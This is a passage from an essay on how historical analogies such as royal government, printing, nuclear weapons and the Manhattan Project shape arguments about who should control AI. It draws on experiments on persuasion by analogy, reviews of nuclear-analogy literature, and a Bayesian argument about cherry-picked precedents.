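In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger action, even though the name of a meeting room has no bearing on whether to defend a country.

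Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The samples were small, but coaches judge players for a living, so experience may not protect people much from being swayed by irrelevant comparisons.

A larger set of experiments found a milder effect. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) described foreign policy crises to 4,444 Americans and varied how a president justified the response. When the president used a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. People seem to treat a precedent as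 one more reason, which is fine if the precedent is a good one.

Experiments on AI have mostly tested wording and metaphors, not historical precedents. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a set of articles. Describing AI in more humanlike terms in neutral articles had little effect on readers' views. But 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

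Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more likely if the articles had changed readers' views than if they had not. The figure for safety testing was 37. Readers' views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace workers barely changed. The nuclear comparison was a small part of what they read, so it may not have caused any of these changes, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

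FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of comparisons between AI and an amplifier, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. All were meant to explain how AI can reproduce bias, and none concerned who should control it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected metaphors from a large sample of Americans, suggests that the public's own metaphors are also mostly about what AI is like to deal with.

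*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of public texts and interviews with technology professionals, found that people fall back on a few familiar images of AI, such as a tool or a companion. It warns that this makes nuanced positions hard to promote. For example, it would be hard to promote tight control of a few dangerous abilities and free access to everything else, because neither the bomb nor the printing press is a good analogy for that policy.

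### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught at Harvard, proposed a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they wanted government staff to follow a routine that would slow the "plunge toward action". Officials would first separate what they knew about a situation from what was unclear and what they presumed. For each precedent someone raised, they would then list its similarities to the present case and its differences. An outline on NASA's history website lists similar steps and includes the question "What is the story?", because officials who know how a problem arose are less likely to mistake it for another.

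Officials had done some of this before the Vietnam decision. In October 1964 Ball wrote a memo arguing that South Vietnam's situation differed from South Korea's. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, its government had been stable, and a large army had openly invaded the country. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a similar memo about Dien Bien Phu. He pointed out that France had been a colonial power, with a public deeply divided over the war. These differences were real, but the United States also lost its war in Vietnam.

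Each man looked hard for differences in the precedent he disliked. A complete list would have helped, but it wouldn't have shown which differences mattered. Officials had to explain why the French lost and then check whether the same cause was present in 1965. If the French lost because they were colonial rulers, the Americans might win. But that difference wouldn't help the Americans if the French lost because the other side would accept far greater losses for far longer.

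Cognitive psychologists find that people often mistake an event's most striking features for its important ones, according to *History, Learning, and International Relations* (E-International Relations). For example, worried scientists wrote to governments about both the atomic bomb and AI, but that striking likeness has no bearing on whether controls on chips would work as well as controls on uranium.

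### Royal government, printing, nuclear weapons and AI

The table compares AI with the three main precedents on six features that could affect who should control it.

| | Royal government | Printing | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Taxes and soldiers | Presses and metal type | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Cost of copying | Very high, since a rival needs an army | Low for a book, high for a press | High for every bomb | Almost nothing for a model's weights, though running them takes chips |
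| Harm one user can do | Little without followers | Little unless readers act | Destruction of a city | Serious computer attacks now, possibly a pandemic later |
| Availability of defence | Refusing taxes or orders | Printing a reply | Very little, so states rely on deterrence | Fairly good for software, perhaps very poor for biology |
| People needed to act | Thousands | A few to print, many to act on what they read | Thousands to build a bomb, a handful to fire it | A large company to train a frontier model, one person to use it |
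| Range of uses | All the business of a state | Anything people can write down | Bombs, and electricity from similar materials | Most work that people do on computers, and more each year |

Parliament restrained English kings by controlling their budget. A legislature can restrain a government with very powerful AI in the same way only while that government needs many people in order to act. Governments still need them, so the inference from royal government is sound for now, but it would fail if AI replaced those people.

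The history of printing suggests that restricting a technology can do a country more harm than good. Applying this to AI requires assuming that a single user can't do enormous harm, or that other people can defend themselves in time. That assumption is reasonable for a model that explains the news, but it would be false for one that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus.

People infer from nuclear weapons that governments can keep dangerous AI in a few hands by controlling chips, as they have controlled uranium and plutonium. The inference holds only if AI, like nuclear weapons, has a chokepoint and is hard to copy. AI has a chokepoint in training, so controls on chips could limit who builds frontier models. But finished models are easy to copy, so the same controls would do much less to limit who uses one after it leaks or its developer publishes it.

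None of these inferences requires AI to resemble the precedent overall. Dwarkesh objects that AI has thousands of uses, like industrialization and unlike a bomb. This affects how much people would lose if inspectors closed a large data centre, and therefore whether governments would agree to inspections, but not whether inspectors can find the data centre.

### What the nuclear comparison is useful for

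Hatz sorted the 43 works in the review of the nuclear analogy into four problem areas:

- Some concern the early years of a technology, when scientists and officials first try to control it.
- Others deal with international security. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a race for a patent. In their model, work on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.
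- A third group proposes international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a favourite model, though most of these works doubt that anyone could copy it directly, since software changes quickly and is hard to inspect.
- The rest look to domestic safety rules, such as making a developer prove in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, as operators of nuclear power stations must.

Hatz found that writers often compare AI to nuclear technology in ways that don't need a close match between the two. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry precisely, and they take warnings from what failed. They also point to bold proposals that officials once took seriously, which makes it easier to discuss similar ideas for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, revived the 1946 idea of international control.

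Hatz is right that these uses need less similarity than copying a policy does, but they also prove less. The soundness of Stafford's model depends on its assumptions, wherever the idea for it came from. American officials seriously considered international ownership of uranium, which shows that people can discuss such a plan, but not that it would work. A warning requires the past and present cases to be alike in at least one respect. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This holds only if today's rivals distrust each other as the Americans and Soviets did, which seems to be true.

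Hatz's method could not have shown how often the comparison between AI and nuclear history misleads people, because the review included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations about AI. Someone who decided that nuclear history was not useful would probably not have written such a work.

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is distorting AI policy, partly through talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before others did. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project began as a race against Germany, but it continued even after American investigators had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. An official who took the precedent seriously would want to know how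 hard China is racing, and what could stop an American project if China turned out not to be racing very hard.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich objects to simple arguments both for and against the nuclear analogy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Critics reply that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, which AI lacks. Röhrlich answers that diplomats and engineers had to negotiate that line, and that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons have been about where it lies. She also thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading.

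Several supposed differences between AI and nuclear technology are weaker than they seem, because people often compare AI as it is now with nuclear technology as it was after decades of treaties and inspections. AI has no accepted line between safe and dangerous uses, but neither did nuclear technology in 1946. However, AI may develop too quickly for decades of negotiation. Hatz notes that nuclear comparisons have already shifted from the 1940s to later treaties and safety rules, and that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

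### How the choice of case can settle the conclusion

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration backed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government. Officials who supported the policy said its critics were repeating Munich, and the critics said the officials were heading for another Vietnam. Both sides were arguing from real disasters, but earlier leaders had drawn lessons from one war that suited the next one less well. Khong describes how British and French leaders in the 1930s were so anxious to avoid another 1914 that they gave way to Hitler, and how American leaders after 1945 were so anxious to avoid another Munich that they fought in Korea and Vietnam.

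Both sides can also cite the same event. Leopold Aschenbrenner treats the Manhattan Project as a model for building AI under government control, while Toby Ord treats it as proof that even the best-guarded project leaks. Someone who wants AI to spread can cite the growth of cities with printing presses, while an opponent can cite the witch-hunting manual that printers sold in those cities.

Even people who agree that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons can disagree about which of their dangers it resembles. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain disruption of the climate and food supply that might follow such a war. The harms it describes are disinformation and the loss of trust in what people see and hear.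 The first comparison supports policies to prevent a single catastrophe, while the second supports policies to limit damage that has already begun. Neither comparison can show which danger is greater, because people have to decide that before they can choose between the two.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) raises a similar problem in its review of Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You*. Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues that ordinary citizens can help steer AI, and draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet. The review calls these curious choices, because one man, Elon Musk, now dominates the American space programme, and the open internet has also made surveillance easier. It suggests comparing AI instead with weapons of mass destruction, which have mostly stayed unused and in the hands of states, and with public utilities such as water and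 electricity.

Harding's examples support public participation, and the reviewer's support control by the state. The lesson of a precedent also depends on where the account ends. The space race looks like a triumph of cooperation if the account ends with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but much less so if it continues to the present. IVF is a better example of careful public regulation, since Britain limited research on embryos to the first 14 days after fertilisation. But fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which made it easier to agree on limits, while AI has too many purposes for one rule of that kind.

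Each of the three main precedents draws attention to a different feature. Royal government highlights how many people a ruler needs, printing highlights how well people can respond to errors, and nuclear weapons highlight how much harm one user can do. Someone who picks a precedent has therefore usually decided which feature matters most, and that decision may be correct but needs its own argument.

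### Using one precedent or several

People have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, according to a survey that Gibbons cites. Only a few of these comparisons come up often. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that officials seldom have time to study history, so they rely on precedents that everyone around them already knows. Blair and colleagues cite Ernest May's finding that officials tend to use the first precedent that comes to mind.

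The obvious way to strengthen an argument from one historical analogy is to add others. The political scientist Alexander George wrote that "attempts to draw lessons from a single case are dangerous", because the next case may differ in an important way. Nobody can rerun the 1946 atomic energy talks with a more generous American offer, so nobody can be sure which feature of the talks made them fail.

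One case proves little. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in two views about attempts to put a dangerous technology under international control. The pessimistic view is that such attempts fail 95% of the time, and the hopeful view is that they fail half the time. The failure of 1946 should raise confidence in the pessimistic view from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. Three unrelated failures, including that one, would raise it to 87%.

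Finding unrelated cases is difficult. *Silicon Sovereigns* also reviews Waqar Zaidi's book on earlier plans to put military aircraft under international control. Zaidi and Allan Dafoe wrote the study of the 1946 talks. In the 1930s and early 1940s, many British and American campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace. In 1944 the great powers settled instead for a promise that countries would lend their own forces to the United Nations. This was a second failure, but it involved the same governments, the same decade and many of the same hopes, so it adds less evidence than an unrelated case would.

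Using several precedents can work well. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy worried that he would repeat the miscalculations of 1914 and that an air strike would look like Pearl Harbor, with the United States as the attacker. He chose a naval blockade, and Khong counts this as a happy exception to the usual misuse of history. But a longer list of precedents also gave Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, one to cite against the blockade. He told Kennedy it was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

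The main objection to using many cases is that more precedents also give people more to choose from. Suppose the hopeful view is true, and each of ten past attempts at international control had a 50% chance of failing. The chance that at least three failed is about 95%, so a pessimist could nearly always find three failures to report. Someone who knew that the pessimist had searched for failures should therefore respond to those three by raising their confidence in the pessimistic view from 50% to only about 51%.

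Choosing cases before looking at how they turned out would reduce this problem. To find out whether controls on chips would work, for example, a researcher could list every technology that depended on a scarce input and then report all the results. Someone would still have to decide which features put a technology on the list, but critics could challenge that decision and propose their own cases before anyone knew which side the cases would help.
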